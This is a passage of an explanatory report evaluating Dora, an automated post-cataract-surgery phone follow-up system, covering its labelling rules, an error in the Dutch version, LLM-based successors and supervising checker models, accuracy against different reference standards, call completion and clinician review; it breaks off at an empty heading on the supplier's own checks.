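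The Dutch version translates the patient's answer into English, works out a reply, and translates the reply into Dutch. Dora has a limited set of sentences, so a bilingual clinician-researcher from outside the development team could check the Dutch wording of all of them. Patients' sentences can't all be checked this way, so the team collected Dutch phrases that the English system had failed to recognise, assigned each to an intent by hand, and added them to the training data.

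Before the study, the same researcher acted out 12 scripted scenarios in both Dutch and English, for a total of 24 calls. Even though the researcher spoke carefully, the software lost or failed to understand the answer about vision once in each language.

### Combining the labels

Dora gives each of the five symptoms one of four labels: absent, present without clinical significance, present with clinical significance, or inconclusive. In outline, it clears a patient only if every label is one of the first two and the patient has asked nothing that the software couldn't answer. Five invented patients show how this works:

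| Patient | Symptom labels | Unanswered question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All absent | None | Cleared |
| B | Redness present but not significant, the rest absent | None | Cleared |
| C | Pain present and significant, the rest absent | None | Flagged |
| D | Floaters inconclusive, the rest absent | None | Flagged |
| E | All absent | "Can I fly next week?" | Flagged |

As a precaution, the software flags a call when information is missing or a question goes beyond what Dora can answer, as with patients D and E. Patient D may have a healthy eye and have been flagged only because of a bad phone line. Patient E needs a reply and probably nothing else. A clinic that receives only the word "flagged" can't tell either of them from patient C, who may have an infection, so it helps if the report includes the reason for the flag.

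A call that reaches the end with answers missing is also different from one that cuts off halfway. The Dutch version counts the first kind as flagged. A hospital comparing Dora's figures with another product's should check that both count such calls the same way.

The default creates extra work, but perhaps less than expected. In the first week after surgery, Dora flagged 12 of 100 patients whom a clinician listening to the recordings would have cleared. Only six answers about redness, pain or vision were incomplete, so they explain at most half of the unnecessary flags. The rest must have had other causes, such as cautious grading of mild symptoms or questions that Dora couldn't answer.

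The bigger weakness of the default is that it applies only when an answer is missing or incomplete, so it isn't triggered if the software records a wrong answer that looks complete.

### The Dutch floaters case

This happened to the two Dutch patients mentioned earlier, who reported new floaters but said "no" when Dora missed the answer and asked again. The software then recorded that they had none. According to the clinician who reviewed the recordings, six of the 100 patients reported new floaters in the first week, so Dora identified only four of them. New floaters are often harmless but can be an early sign of a torn retina, which is why Dora asks about them.

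The confidence threshold worked as intended. It is there to stop the software from acting on an answer it hasn't understood, and the software didn't act on the first answer. The second answer was a plain "no", which is very easy to classify. Its score would have been high, and correctly so, because the patient did say no. A confidence score measures how well the software has matched one utterance to a meaning, not whether the answer is true or consistent with what the patient said ten seconds earlier.

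A stricter threshold would not have helped, since a clear "no" passes almost any threshold, and neither would more repeats, since the first repeat produced the wrong answer. It is unknown why the patients changed their answers. They may have thought Dora was asking about floaters other than the ones they had just mentioned. Or they may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, as people often do when an official asks them something twice.

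The mistake was to let the second answer replace the first. A safer rule would label the symptom inconclusive whenever a "no" follows an answer the software could not interpret, and the cautious default would then flag the call. But this would also flag every patient who coughed, said "pardon?" and then truthfully said no. To flag fewer of these patients, Dora could say that it missed the first answer and ask the patient to repeat it, instead of asking the question again.

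Neither patient seems to have been harmed by this. Dora cleared nobody that week who the reviewing clinician thought needed a review, so either something else in the call flagged these two patients or the clinician judged their floaters unimportant. That was lucky, because Dora could have cleared a patient with new floaters and no other complaint after the same exchange.

### A language model in front of fixed rules

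The planned ten-language trial at Moorfields will use an LLM for the first half of this process and keep the fixed algorithm at the end. According to Sevgi and colleagues, the LLM will confirm the patient's identity, gather the clinical information, answer questions and summarise the clinical data.

This split makes sense because an LLM copes better with long or roundabout answers, and Ufonia doesn't have to write a separate set of phrases for every language. The fixed algorithm keeps the final decision predictable. Five symptoms with four possible labels make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 when combined with whether there is an unanswered question. If the trial version keeps the Dutch labels, a tester could run all of these combinations in an afternoon and confirm that no dangerous one leads to "cleared". Testers can't check an LLM this way because there is no limit to what patients may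 say to it.

But the test would cover only the rules, which work only on what the LLM has extracted. A patient might say, "It aches at night, but my sister's did too, so I'm not worried." If the LLM summarises this as "no concerning pain", the algorithm receives "pain absent" and clears the patient. Every rule has worked correctly, but the judgement that the pain didn't matter came from the LLM's summary instead of from rules that people can inspect.

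The current version has a milder form of the same weakness, since its rules depend on the classifier. It is milder because the classifier has to choose from a fixed list, and the software asks again when the score is low. An LLM can write an equally fluent summary whether or not the patient's answer was clear. It could also fill a gap with a plausible answer, and the cautious default would then not apply, because it depends on the gap being visible.

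Fixed rules stop the LLM from inventing its own standard for who needs a clinician, but they can't stop it from passing false information to the algorithm. To guard against that, the designers could make the LLM choose among the same four labels, including "inconclusive", and attach the patient's exact words to each choice. A rule or a second model could then compare the words with the label. Sevgi and colleagues don't describe a check of this kind, but they do describe two human checks. Ufonia reviews the quality and safety of the conversations, and clinicians review the report. Like the algorithm, a clinician who reads only the summary can't tell whether the LLM recorded the patient's answers correctly.

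It is also unclear how new the LLM version is. Ellis and colleagues write that an LLM-based agent conducted the 21 live cataract calls in their 2025 study. This is hard to reconcile with the rule-based engine that Sevgi and colleagues describe, since the two papers share authors. The calls may have come from a separate deployment, or one description may be imprecise. A hospital should get written confirmation of which version it would use, because a safety result for one kind of system doesn't apply to the other.

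### The errors that language models add

A system with a fixed stock of sentences can say the wrong one, but an LLM can also make one up. Some of the most specific figures on such errors come from Polaris, a system made by the American company Hippocratic AI, which telephones patients about matters such as medicines, test results and appointments. The worst scheduling error is to tell a patient that an appointment exists when it doesn't. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a company report, gives the rate of this error before any checking as 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions, or about one in 200.

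Unsuitable advice is harder to count, because a sentence can be true in general and wrong for the person hearing it. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is six months pregnant and asks a general-purpose model whether she can take aspirin. The model told her to consult her doctor, then added that low-dose aspirin may be recommended in certain situations and that higher doses usually are not. The paper rates this reply as high-risk because only women with particular risk factors should take aspirin, and the model hadn't asked about any. A worried patient could easily take the reply as permission, though the rating seems harsh given that the model first told her to consult her doctor. The equivalent after cataract surgery would be telling a patient when people normally stop their eye drops, when that patient's surgeon had wanted them to continue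 for longer.

The written record can also differ from what the patient said. Polaris fills in forms from its calls, and reviewers at Hippocratic AI checked every field for a random 2.5% of calls in late 2025. In two review periods, 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls needed at least one field corrected. In a long call with digressions, the model could attach an answer to the wrong question, or overwrite a correct answer with something unrelated. The software therefore reads names, medicines, dates and phone numbers back to the patient, and records them only if the patient confirms them.

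Those low error rates are probably too optimistic for symptom checks, because many of the fields were things like names, contact details and preferences. Deciding whether "a bit achy" counts as significant pain is harder than taking down a phone number, and two reviewers may not agree on the right answer.

### Models that check one another

Polaris is also the best-documented attempt to catch such errors during the call. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) describe the original version in *Polaris*. A main model held the conversation while specialist models followed it. The specialists covered medicines, test results, diet, hospital policy, privacy, the checklist of questions, and when to bring in a person. The medication specialist could, for instance, detect when the main model confused 40 mg of a water tablet twice a day with 80 mg once a day. Ordinary program code passed messages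 between the models and added the specialists' findings to the main model's instructions.

The specialist models raised false alarms that distracted the main model, and two of them could give it conflicting instructions. A finding could also arrive after the conversation had moved on, so the software had to delete outdated instructions. If the patient started talking again, all the models had to restart with the new words.

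The 2026 version has more than thirty of these supervising models, plus verifiers that check the main model's statements against an outside source. When a patient is told that an appointment has been booked, a verifier checks the scheduling system, and the software can correct a mistake before the call ends. With this check, the rate of invented appointments fell from 0.49% to 0.13%. A slower check after the call caught the rest within minutes, so staff could call the patients back. The audit covered "thousands" of interactions, so 0.13% may represent only a handful of cases.

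Mukherjee and colleagues report much larger gains elsewhere in the 2026 paper. The error rate on medicines fell from 3.1% for the main model alone to 0.01% for the full system, and the error rate on decisions about passing a patient to a person fell from 7.4% to 0.07%. These are the company's own figures, and the table that contains them combines several kinds of evaluation, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The checks plausibly help, but someone outside the company needs to confirm that they remove 99% of errors.

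These checks are probably less reliable for symptoms than for appointments. The appointment verifier works well because it consults the hospital's diary, which is independent of the conversation. For pain or floaters, the patient is the only source, and thirty models that read the same faulty transcript can all agree on the same wrong answer. Hippocratic AI's own audit is consistent with this. Of the calls with a faulty form, 60% went wrong because of speech recognition or the surrounding software, and 40% because of the model that filled in the form.

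Polaris therefore also checks the transcription. One-word answers are easy to mishear, for example "no" as "now" or "five" as "fine". When the transcript contains a single word, the software lists similar-sounding words, and another model picks the one that best fits the conversation. In the company's recordings, this cut errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2%. However, the method favours the expected answer, which three weeks after cataract surgery is that everything is fine. A hospital considering this check for symptom calls should test it separately on patients who have something wrong.

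A supervising model might well have caught the Dutch floaters error if the patient's first answer had reached the transcript in some form, because the model could have detected the conflict between the two answers. If the speech software had dropped the first answer altogether, the transcript would have contained only a question, the same question repeated and a "no", with nothing to suggest a problem.

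### How much checking fits into a pause

People in conversation usually leave gaps of only about a fifth of a second between turns. Software can't match that, but callers begin to interrupt or lose interest if the delays are much longer than a second. Mukherjee and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, divide that second roughly as follows:

| Task | Time in milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| Noticing that the patient has finished, and completing the transcript | 150–300 |
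| Starting the reply (language model) | about 500 |
| Starting the speech | 100–200 |
| Total | 750–1,000 |

The phone line adds further delay. The check on one-word answers takes 100 milliseconds, which just about fits in the time available, but a thorough check of every reply takes too long. CareGuardAI, which Nasarian and colleagues built for written questions, sorts each question by risk, may ask the patient for missing details, and drafts an answer. Two further models then score the draft for clinical risk and invented content, and the system releases the answer only if both scores are low enough. The process takes 13.8 seconds on average. Someone typing a question may be willing to wait that long, but a patient on the phone would think the call had dropped.

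Polaris deals with this by having the main model wait for a specialist's finding only when the reply depends on it, in which case the patient hears a longer pause. Other specialists work in the background, and their findings affect a later turn. When a check runs in the background, the patient may hear a wrong statement before the correction, or hang up without hearing the correction at all. Designers have to decide in advance which subjects justify a pause. Medicines surely do, and so does any answer that might persuade a patient to ignore a symptom. The software can also make the pause tolerable by saying that it needs a moment to check, as a nurse would.

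The time limit applies only to what the patient hears. The outcome goes to the clinic after the call, so a check can take 14 seconds or ten minutes without keeping the patient waiting. In 2023, according to Kaas and colleagues, Ufonia checked the quality of Dora's calls before it returned the results to the hospital. A hospital that uses an LLM could have a second model compare the summary with the full transcript before the results go back, and send any mismatch to a person. Bad advice given during the call is harder to correct, because the patient may have acted on it before anyone rings back.

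## How accurate the outcomes are, and against what comparison

Papers about Dora usually cite a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. Both figures come from calls made in 2021 and 2022, and they measure how often Dora agreed with an ophthalmologist listening to the same call, not how often it was right about the patient's eye. When researchers compared the Dutch version with a clinician's own phone call to the patient, specificity was 42%. Clinicians who examined patients in person found problems in some whom both Dora and a listening clinician had cleared.

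These results don't contradict one another, because each reference standard answers a different question:

| Reference standard | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| A clinician listens to the same call | Did the software judge the conversation as a clinician would? |
| A clinician makes a separate call | Would a clinician who phoned the patient have found anything to act on? |
| A clinician examines the eye | Was anything wrong with the eye? |

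### A clinician judging the same call

Meinert and colleagues tested the first version, Dora R1, in Oxford and London. Of 767 suitable patients, 225 agreed to take part, and 202 remained in the analysis. One of two ophthalmologists listened to each call and, without seeing Dora's decisions, judged the five symptoms and the overall outcome. Dora completed 195 calls without help:

| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Total |
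| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora flagged | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora cleared | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

Sensitivity is therefore 60/64, or 94%, and specificity is 113/131, or 86%. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data, are 85% to 98% for sensitivity and 79% to 92% for specificity.

The four patients whom Dora cleared against the ophthalmologist's judgement needed no further review after a clinician phoned them. The ophthalmologists were cautious too, as they wanted 64 patients reviewed, but only 23 of these needed a face-to-face appointment after the call back, and 21 needed a change in their care. None of the 21 were among the four Dora cleared, so Dora had flagged them all. About a quarter of the 78 patients Dora flagged therefore needed a change in care, although the ophthalmologists had agreed that three quarters of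 them needed review.

Meinert and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Two people who each clear most patients will often agree even if neither is listening. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.887 - 0.534}{1 - 0.534} = 0.76$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Meinert and colleagues call their results moderate to strong.

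Dora did less well on individual symptoms than it did overall. It recognised only 8 of the 12 patients with a vision problem and 20 of the 23 with new floaters. The vision question required a yes or no answer, which made it hard for patients to describe subtle problems. Ufonia has since changed the question. Dora caught both cases of redness, but with so few cases the confidence interval starts at 16%. Many disagreements arose when a patient's answer mixed positives and negatives, such as "no, yes".

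The symptom figures also leave out answers that Dora or the ophthalmologist couldn't hear or understand. Dora missed 47 of 995 possible answers this way, compared with 10 for the ophthalmologists. The figures therefore measure Dora's judgement only on answers that both could make out, which are presumably the easier ones.

A single ophthalmologist judged each call, so the trial can't show how often two ophthalmologists would disagree. Dora and the ophthalmologist differed on 22 of 195 calls. If two ophthalmologists would also differ on about 20, Dora is doing as well as could be expected, but if they would differ on only five, most of the 22 are probably Dora's mistakes. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that several judges would have made a stronger standard.

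In the Dutch study, a clinician listened to recordings afterwards, also without seeing Dora's decisions. Wanten and colleagues had results for 100 patients one week after surgery and 98 patients at four weeks. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flagged | 44 | 29 |
| Only Dora flagged | 12 | 15 |
| Only the clinician flagged | 0 | 2 |
| Both cleared | 44 | 52 |
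| Sensitivity | 100% | 94% |
| Specificity | 79% | 78% |

These figures are close to the British ones, which is encouraging for a version that has to translate every answer. Dora missed none of the five symptoms at week 4, so the clinician presumably had some other reason for concern about the two patients Dora wrongly cleared.

Kappa can be low when a symptom is rare, even if agreement is high. At week 1, only one patient had significant pain. Dora identified that patient but also wrongly flagged three others, so agreement was 97% but kappa was only 0.39. Wanten and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for new floaters at week 4, but this is probably a misprint. Their other figures imply that Dora reported new floaters in 15 patients and the clinician in four, which would give a kappa of about 0.38.

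Listening to the same call is a good test of whether the software interprets patients' answers correctly, but the listener hears only the answers to Dora's questions. If a patient forgets to mention something, or a question leads them to the wrong answer, the software and the listener can make the same mistake, and the study will count it as agreement.

### A clinician making a separate call

Wanten and colleagues could compare Dora with usual care because the Dutch patients normally got a call from a clinician in the first week. A clinician can ask a follow-up question, notice hesitation and settle a small worry during the call. The clinicians didn't know what Dora had recommended. The comparison covers 87 patients, because 13 others had lenses that correct astigmatism and went to the hospital instead.

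| | Clinician found a concern | Clinician found none | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora flagged | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Dora cleared | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 1 | 86 | 87 |

Dora caught the one patient with a concern, so its sensitivity was 100%. One patient is very little evidence. When software catches all $n$ affected patients, the method that Wanten and colleagues use puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at

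$$\frac{n}{n + 3.84}$$

For one patient, the lower end is 1/4.84, or 20.7%, so the result is compatible with software that misses most of the patients who need help. Raising the lower end to 90% would take 35 affected patients with none missed, or about 3,000 calls at a rate of one affected patient in 87 calls.

The specificity of 42% is better established, with an interval from 32% to 52%. Dora did nothing differently in the same week when it achieved 79% against the listening clinician. The specificity is lower here because the standard changed from whether the conversation contained a reason for concern to whether a clinician on the phone found one.

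The clinician who listened to the 100 recordings would also have had low specificity against the separate call, at 65% at best. That clinician flagged 44 patients. Even if all 13 patients missing from the comparison were among those 44, the clinician flagged at least 31 of the remaining 87, and at most one of those needed action. A large part of the drop therefore comes from judging patients on a fixed set of questions, whether Dora or a clinician does the judging. A clinician on the phone can ask whether a red eye is improving, or answer the patient's question that made Dora flag the case.

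This comparison is the most useful one for a hospital that already phones its patients. Dora would have spared the clinicians 36 of 87 calls. In the other 51 cases, someone would still have had to phone the patient and would almost always have found nothing wrong.

### An examination in person

The Dutch patients had a hospital visit four weeks after surgery, within a day of their second Dora call. Staff tested their vision and examined the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope that shines a narrow beam of light into it. Four patients whom Dora had cleared needed an unexpected change in their care, such as new eye drops or an extra visit. Wanten and colleagues report this as 4.1% of the 98 patients, but Dora had cleared only 54 of them, so the risk for a cleared patient was 4 in 54, or 7.4%.

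The clinician who listened to the Dora calls also missed the four patients that Dora missed. Three of them had no symptoms, but the slit lamp showed inflammatory cells in the fluid at the front of the eye. One of the three also had a fragment of the old lens left inside. All three received steroid drops and further appointments. The fourth patient reported double vision at the visit, and an eye-movement specialist traced it to the other eye, which had undergone retinal surgery.

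No call that relies on symptoms could have found the first three. A patient with a few inflammatory cells in the eye and a patient with a healthy eye may both say that their eye is white and comfortable and that they see well. Software that receives only these answers must treat both patients alike, so to catch the inflammation it would have to flag everyone who feels fine. Better speech recognition, a more capable language model or a nurse making the call would not help.

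Human callers have been a reasonable benchmark for low-risk patients, but there is little evidence on other patients, even for human callers. *Virtual follow-up after cataract surgery*, a systematic review with searches up to October 2023, included only studies of telephone follow-up, and most participants were low-risk patients who had had uneventful operations.

The British trial contains a similar result that its headline figures hide. Among the 117 patients whom Dora cleared, 11 (9%) later had an unexpected change in their care. But the two hospitals looked for problems very differently:

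| | Oxford | Imperial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared by Dora | 80 | 37 |
| Seen at a planned review | 39 | 37 |
| Change in care at a planned review | 3 | 7 |
| Share of cleared patients | 4% | 19% |

The eleventh patient, at Imperial, came in unexpectedly with recurrent inflammation 44 days after the call. Imperial examined every cleared patient, while Oxford examined only about half. The 9% figure therefore averages thorough and partial checking, and 19% is the better estimate of what an examination finds. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on 37 patients, with an interval from about 9% to 34%.

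These cases do not by themselves show whether the patients were harmed. In Wanten and colleagues' summary of the ten cases from planned reviews, five patients had inflammatory cells, three had macular oedema (a swelling of the central retina that can blur vision), one had an unexpected need for glasses, and one had early clouding behind the new lens. Meinert and colleagues note that doctors often leave mild inflammation untreated if the patient has no symptoms. The Dutch researchers cite trials in which 2.7% to 3.8% of patients on placebo drops developed macular oedema, compared with 1.4% to 3.8% of those on steroids, so the drops may make little difference.

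This argument is fair for inflammatory cells but weaker for a retained lens fragment, which can lead to chronic inflammation, glaucoma or corneal damage. Examinations detect both harmless and serious findings, and a change of eye drops counts the same as an urgent procedure. A hospital that wants to stop examining patients needs to know how many of the missed findings would have harmed someone. The published counts are too small to answer that, but they suggest most would not have.

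### The Ontario results

The Canadian results look better than expected from this reasoning. Hatamnejad and colleagues tested Dora-CA1 at a high-volume surgical centre in Ontario. Dora called patients one day before their one-week visit, where an optometrist examined them. It had 96% sensitivity and 76.6% specificity for raised eye pressure, inflammation of the iris and other findings that needed review.

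A sensitivity of 96% is surprisingly high, because raised pressure and mild inflammation often cause no symptoms. Patients may have had more symptoms at one week than at four, or the optometrists may have counted findings that patients would notice themselves. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many patients were affected. If the calculation included all 161 completed calls, both percentages would fit Dora detecting either 23 of 24 affected patients or 48 of 50, and the second result would be much stronger evidence.

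*Feasibility of an artificial intelligence phone call for post-operative week 1 assessment* (Hatamnejad, Somani and colleagues, 2024) appears to report an earlier stage of the same work, with different results. The study recruited 198 patients at an Ontario centre between July and September 2023, and 124 finished the call. Dora cleared 81, of whom seven reported symptoms such as dry eye or visual concerns at the visit the next day. None needed a change in care that averted serious harm. Of the 43 patients Dora flagged, six had no clinical issue.

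If the seven count as missed, sensitivity is 37/44, or 84%, and specificity is 74/80, or 93%. If dry eye doesn't count as a clinically relevant concern, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, as they did in the later figures, though new patients may explain that change equally well. A hospital should check which findings each study counted before comparing their percentages.

### Hospital records as a substitute

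Once a hospital uses the calls routinely, it stops examining most of the cleared patients, which leaves no reference standard for them. Higham and colleagues therefore searched the records at Oxford and Buckinghamshire. Of 767 patients whom Dora had cleared, four had an unexpected change in their care within two weeks of the call. From this they calculated a negative predictive value of 99.5%, meaning that 99.5% of cleared patients needed no intervention.

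That is a count of problems that came to light. Only 81 of the 767 patients had a face-to-face review within three months, and another 39 had a telephone review. The other 647 were counted as successes unless they returned to the same hospital, even if they went elsewhere or had inflammation that nobody detected. The two-week limit also raises the negative predictive value. Over three months, 12 cleared patients had a change in care after an unplanned visit and two after a planned visit, which lowers the value to about 98%.

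Some of those later problems were not mistakes at the time of the call. The most common was macular oedema, which typically appears four to six weeks after surgery, and Dora calls at three weeks. Patients usually felt well during the call and noticed symptoms only after they had stopped their drops. Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks. It would catch patients whose symptoms had started by then, but would still miss those who couldn't notice their swelling.

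In one of the four early misses, Dora had flagged the patient, who had a retained lens fragment, but a quality reviewer at Ufonia changed the outcome to cleared. The 99.5% figure therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and Ufonia's staff.

Despite its gaps, the record search provides evidence that the trials can't. Clearing hundreds of patients in ordinary care did not lead to a surge in emergency visits. Two of the 767 came to eye casualty within two weeks with something that changed their care. A hospital can use the same search to monitor its own service, as long as it doesn't treat the result as a measure of accuracy.

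### What a flag or a clearance is worth

Sensitivity starts from patients who have a problem. A clinician reading a report starts from the other end, with a flag or a clearance, and wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who need a clinician, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared patients who don't:

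$$\text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{TN}{TN + FN}$$

The results so far give these values. The last column shows the NPV of an imaginary program that clears everybody.

| Comparison | PPV | NPV | NPV if everyone is cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same call, Meinert and colleagues | 60/78 = 77% | 113/117 = 97% | 67% |
| Same call, Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | 44/56 = 79% | 44/44 = 100% | 56% |
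| Same call, Wanten and colleagues, week 4 | 29/44 = 66% | 52/54 = 96% | 68% |
| Separate call, Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | 1/51 = 2% | 36/36 = 100% | 99% |
| Examination, Wanten and colleagues, week 4 | not given | 50/54 = 93% | not given |
| Examination, Meinert and colleagues, Imperial only | not given | 30/37 = 81% | not given |
| Records, Higham and colleagues | 75/446 = 17% | 763/767 = 99.5% | 93% |

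The PPV ranges from 2% to 79% for essentially the same product, depending on what "needs a clinician" means. Most flags are right if it means that a listener would want to follow something up, but most are false alarms if it means that somebody has to act. A clinic planning its staffing should use the lower figures to estimate how many callbacks will require no action.

The last column shows the NPV from clearing every patient, which is a useful check on high NPVs. In the Dutch telephone comparison, Dora's NPV was 100%, compared with 99% for clearing everyone, and one patient accounts for the whole difference.

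How common problems are affects both values, even if the software stays the same. In the British trial the ophthalmologists wanted a third of patients reviewed. Meinert and colleagues cite a national audit in which about 5% of cataract operations had a postoperative complication. Applying the trial's sensitivity and specificity to a group in which 5% need a clinician gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9375 \times 0.05}{0.9375 \times 0.05 + 0.1374 \times 0.95} = 26\%$$

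and an NPV of 99.6%. This is only an illustration, because sensitivity and specificity would probably change too if the standard were actual complications. It does show why a hospital with healthier patients will see more false alarms per flag and a better-looking NPV, without any change in the software.

The two examination rows have no PPV because neither paper reports how many of the flagged patients had problems at those visits. Sensitivity against an examination can't be calculated without that number either. This is the most important gap in the British and Dutch results, because seven missed problems would be a much worse result if Dora had caught three others than if it had caught thirty.

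### Calls that never produce an outcome

All these accuracy figures cover completed calls. The share of patients who complete one varies a great deal:

| Study | Patients | Completed the call | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meinert and colleagues | 202 | 195 | 97% |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | 105 | 100 | 95% |
| Higham and colleagues | 1,580 | 1,213 | 77% |
| Hatamnejad and colleagues | 326 | 161 | 49% |

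The top two rows describe volunteers who had agreed to talk to software. The British figure also excludes 12 people who didn't pick up, and counting them lowers it to 195 of 214, or 91%. Of the seven calls that Dora didn't complete, three broke down while it was checking the patient's identity.

The 77% from Oxford and Buckinghamshire is a better guide for a British hospital because the call was the standard follow-up there. In Ontario, 272 patients answered but 111 didn't finish. Only 54 didn't answer, so dropouts during the call must account for most of the failures, although Hatamnejad and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to missed or unreceived calls. The identity check is a plausible reason for the dropouts. In the 2024 conference abstract, a third of patients never got through it, mostly because Dora didn't recognise the way they confirmed their details or because they suspected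 a spam call.

Even a system with high sensitivity can miss many problems if patients don't finish the call. If problems were as common among the Ontario patients who didn't finish as among those who did, Dora would have identified 96% of the problems in 49% of the patients, or about 47% of all problems. Whether the rest were found would depend entirely on what the clinic did next. The true figure could be higher or lower, because people who are worried about their eye may be more likely to stay on the line, while people who feel unwell or can't hear properly may be less likely to.

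### Rare emergencies and simulated patients

The most serious complications barely appear in the evidence. No patient in the British trial had endophthalmitis (a severe infection inside the eye) or a detached retina. Meinert and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that a hospital needs high confidence that Dora would detect both, but the trial can't provide that confidence. By the formula above, showing a sensitivity of at least 90% takes 35 cases without a miss. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, collecting 35 cases would take about 35,000 completed calls.

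Simulated calls avoid this problem because a tester can act out as many infections as the developer wants. The script then serves as the reference standard, so everyone knows the right answer in advance, which is an advantage over relying on an ophthalmologist's opinion. The weakness is that the scriptwriter also decides how a patient with a detached retina describes the symptoms on the phone.

The Dutch study shows that simulated calls can fail to reveal errors that occur with real patients. In the scripted calls before the study, Dora assessed floaters correctly in all 12 scenarios, which included the most severe outcomes. It then missed floaters in the two patients who changed their answer when Dora repeated the question. A clinician-researcher following a script had no reason to change an answer.

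A safety claim based on 300,000 simulated calls would have a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval would only reflect how precisely the developer had measured performance on test patients. Before giving such a claim much weight, a hospital should find out who played the patients and who judged the calls. Nurses and doctors tend to describe symptoms in clear clinical terms, and calls with another computer program lack complications such as hearing aids and background noise. Judges who work for the developer, or who see the intended answer first, may also be lenient. Test calls are good for finding dangerous replies before a patient hears them, but they can't show how often real patients hang up, play down their pain or have a problem they can't feel.

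### Who ran the studies

Ufonia's staff are involved in nearly all of this evidence. Nick de Pennington, the company's director, and Aisling Higham, an ophthalmologist who now works there, co-authored the British trial, the Dutch study, the 2024 Ontario abstract and the evaluation at Oxford and Buckinghamshire. Higham judged the Oxford calls in the British trial before she joined the company, and the ophthalmologist who judged the London calls also joined later.

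The National Institute for Health Research and NHSX, then the NHS's digital unit, funded the British trial with public money. University staff did the statistical analysis, and the ophthalmologists couldn't see Dora's decisions. These safeguards protect well against a biased count, but less well against a favourable choice of standard, such as treating agreement with a listener as the main result. An SBRI Healthcare grant to Ufonia itself supported the evaluation by Higham and colleagues, and two of the hospital doctors who co-wrote it held options on company shares.

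*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, an outside review from Zagreb published in 2026, calls conversational follow-up one of the clearest examples of AI in cataract care that has reached clinical testing at more than one hospital. It bases this on the British trial and adds no new patients, and its literature search ended in March 2025. None of the four Dora projects randomly assigned patients to a software call or usual care, so they can't show whether patients do better or worse when software makes the call.

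The versions of Dora also differ. Higham and colleagues evaluated R2, but the 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity they attribute to it belong to R1. R2 may well be better, since Ufonia had changed the vision question, but that change is a reason to measure accuracy again. The system in the multilingual trial that Sevgi and colleagues describe will differ more from R1, because an LLM will conduct the conversation.

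## Who reviews the outcomes, and how much they check

When the software wrongly clears a patient, a clinician may still catch the mistake, depending on what the clinician looks at and when. Clinician review is a clinician's check of a call outcome, using the report, the transcript or the recording. It takes four main forms:

- In live supervision, a clinician listens to the call as it happens and can interrupt.
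- In full review, a clinician checks every outcome after the call, before the hospital acts on it.
- In flag-only review, a clinician checks the flagged calls, and the hospital discharges cleared patients without anyone opening their reports.
- In an audit, a reviewer checks a sample of calls later, when the hospital has already acted on them.

A hospital can combine these forms of review, most obviously flag-only review with an audit. The table shows which errors a clinician could catch under each form, assuming that full review means reading the written summary and that auditors listen to recordings.

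| Error | Live supervision | Full review | Flag-only review | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software flagged a patient who needs nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the sample includes flagged calls |
| The software misheard a symptom and cleared the patient | Yes, during the call | No | No | Yes, if the call is in the sample, but after discharge |
| The software recorded the answers correctly but cleared a patient it should have flagged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the call is in the sample, but after discharge |
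| The patient has a problem without symptoms | No | No | No | No |

Clinicians who review only flagged reports can remove false alarms, but they can't find a wrongly cleared patient because they never see that patient's report.

Full review includes the patients the software cleared, but a reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell when the software has recorded an answer wrongly. In the Dutch floaters case, the two patients' summaries would have looked like those of patients who had never noticed any floaters. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to listen to the recording or read a transcript that included the patient's first answer. Reading the summary does help a reviewer catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts, for example when the software treats blurred vision as unimportant in a patient whose medical record gives a reason to worry.

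Sevgi and colleagues describe a planned trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital that uses full review. This design protects patients against a bad recommendation, but less well against a bad summary.

### Live supervision in the British trial

The registration of the British trial, ISRCTN's *An evaluation of Ufonia's conversational agent Dora for cataract surgery follow-up* (2022), states that a clinician would supervise the entire conversation because nobody had yet shown that the system was effective. The clinician could interrupt if Dora did not collect enough information. The main result included agreement between Dora and the clinician and whether the clinician had to interrupt with clarifying questions.

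Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Artificial intelligence can enhance patient care after cataract surgery* describes an ophthalmologist monitoring the calls "for the purpose of the study". This supervision was a research measure and not a model for the routine service. Automated calls save a doctor no time if the doctor listens to every one.

Accuracy measured under live supervision does not show how safe an unsupervised service is. Meinert and colleagues report that the ophthalmologists, not Dora, decided each patient's care. If one of the four patients whom Dora cleared against the ophthalmologist's judgement had had an infection, the clinician's call back would probably have caught it, and the trial would have recorded a disagreement instead of an injury. In a service where clinicians review only flagged calls, the same patient would have been discharged without a clinician's review.

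The supervisors could also judge more independently than most reviewers can, because they couldn't see Dora's decisions. A clinician doing full review in an ordinary clinic opens a report that already shows the software's decision, and may be less likely to disagree with it.

### The supplier's own checks

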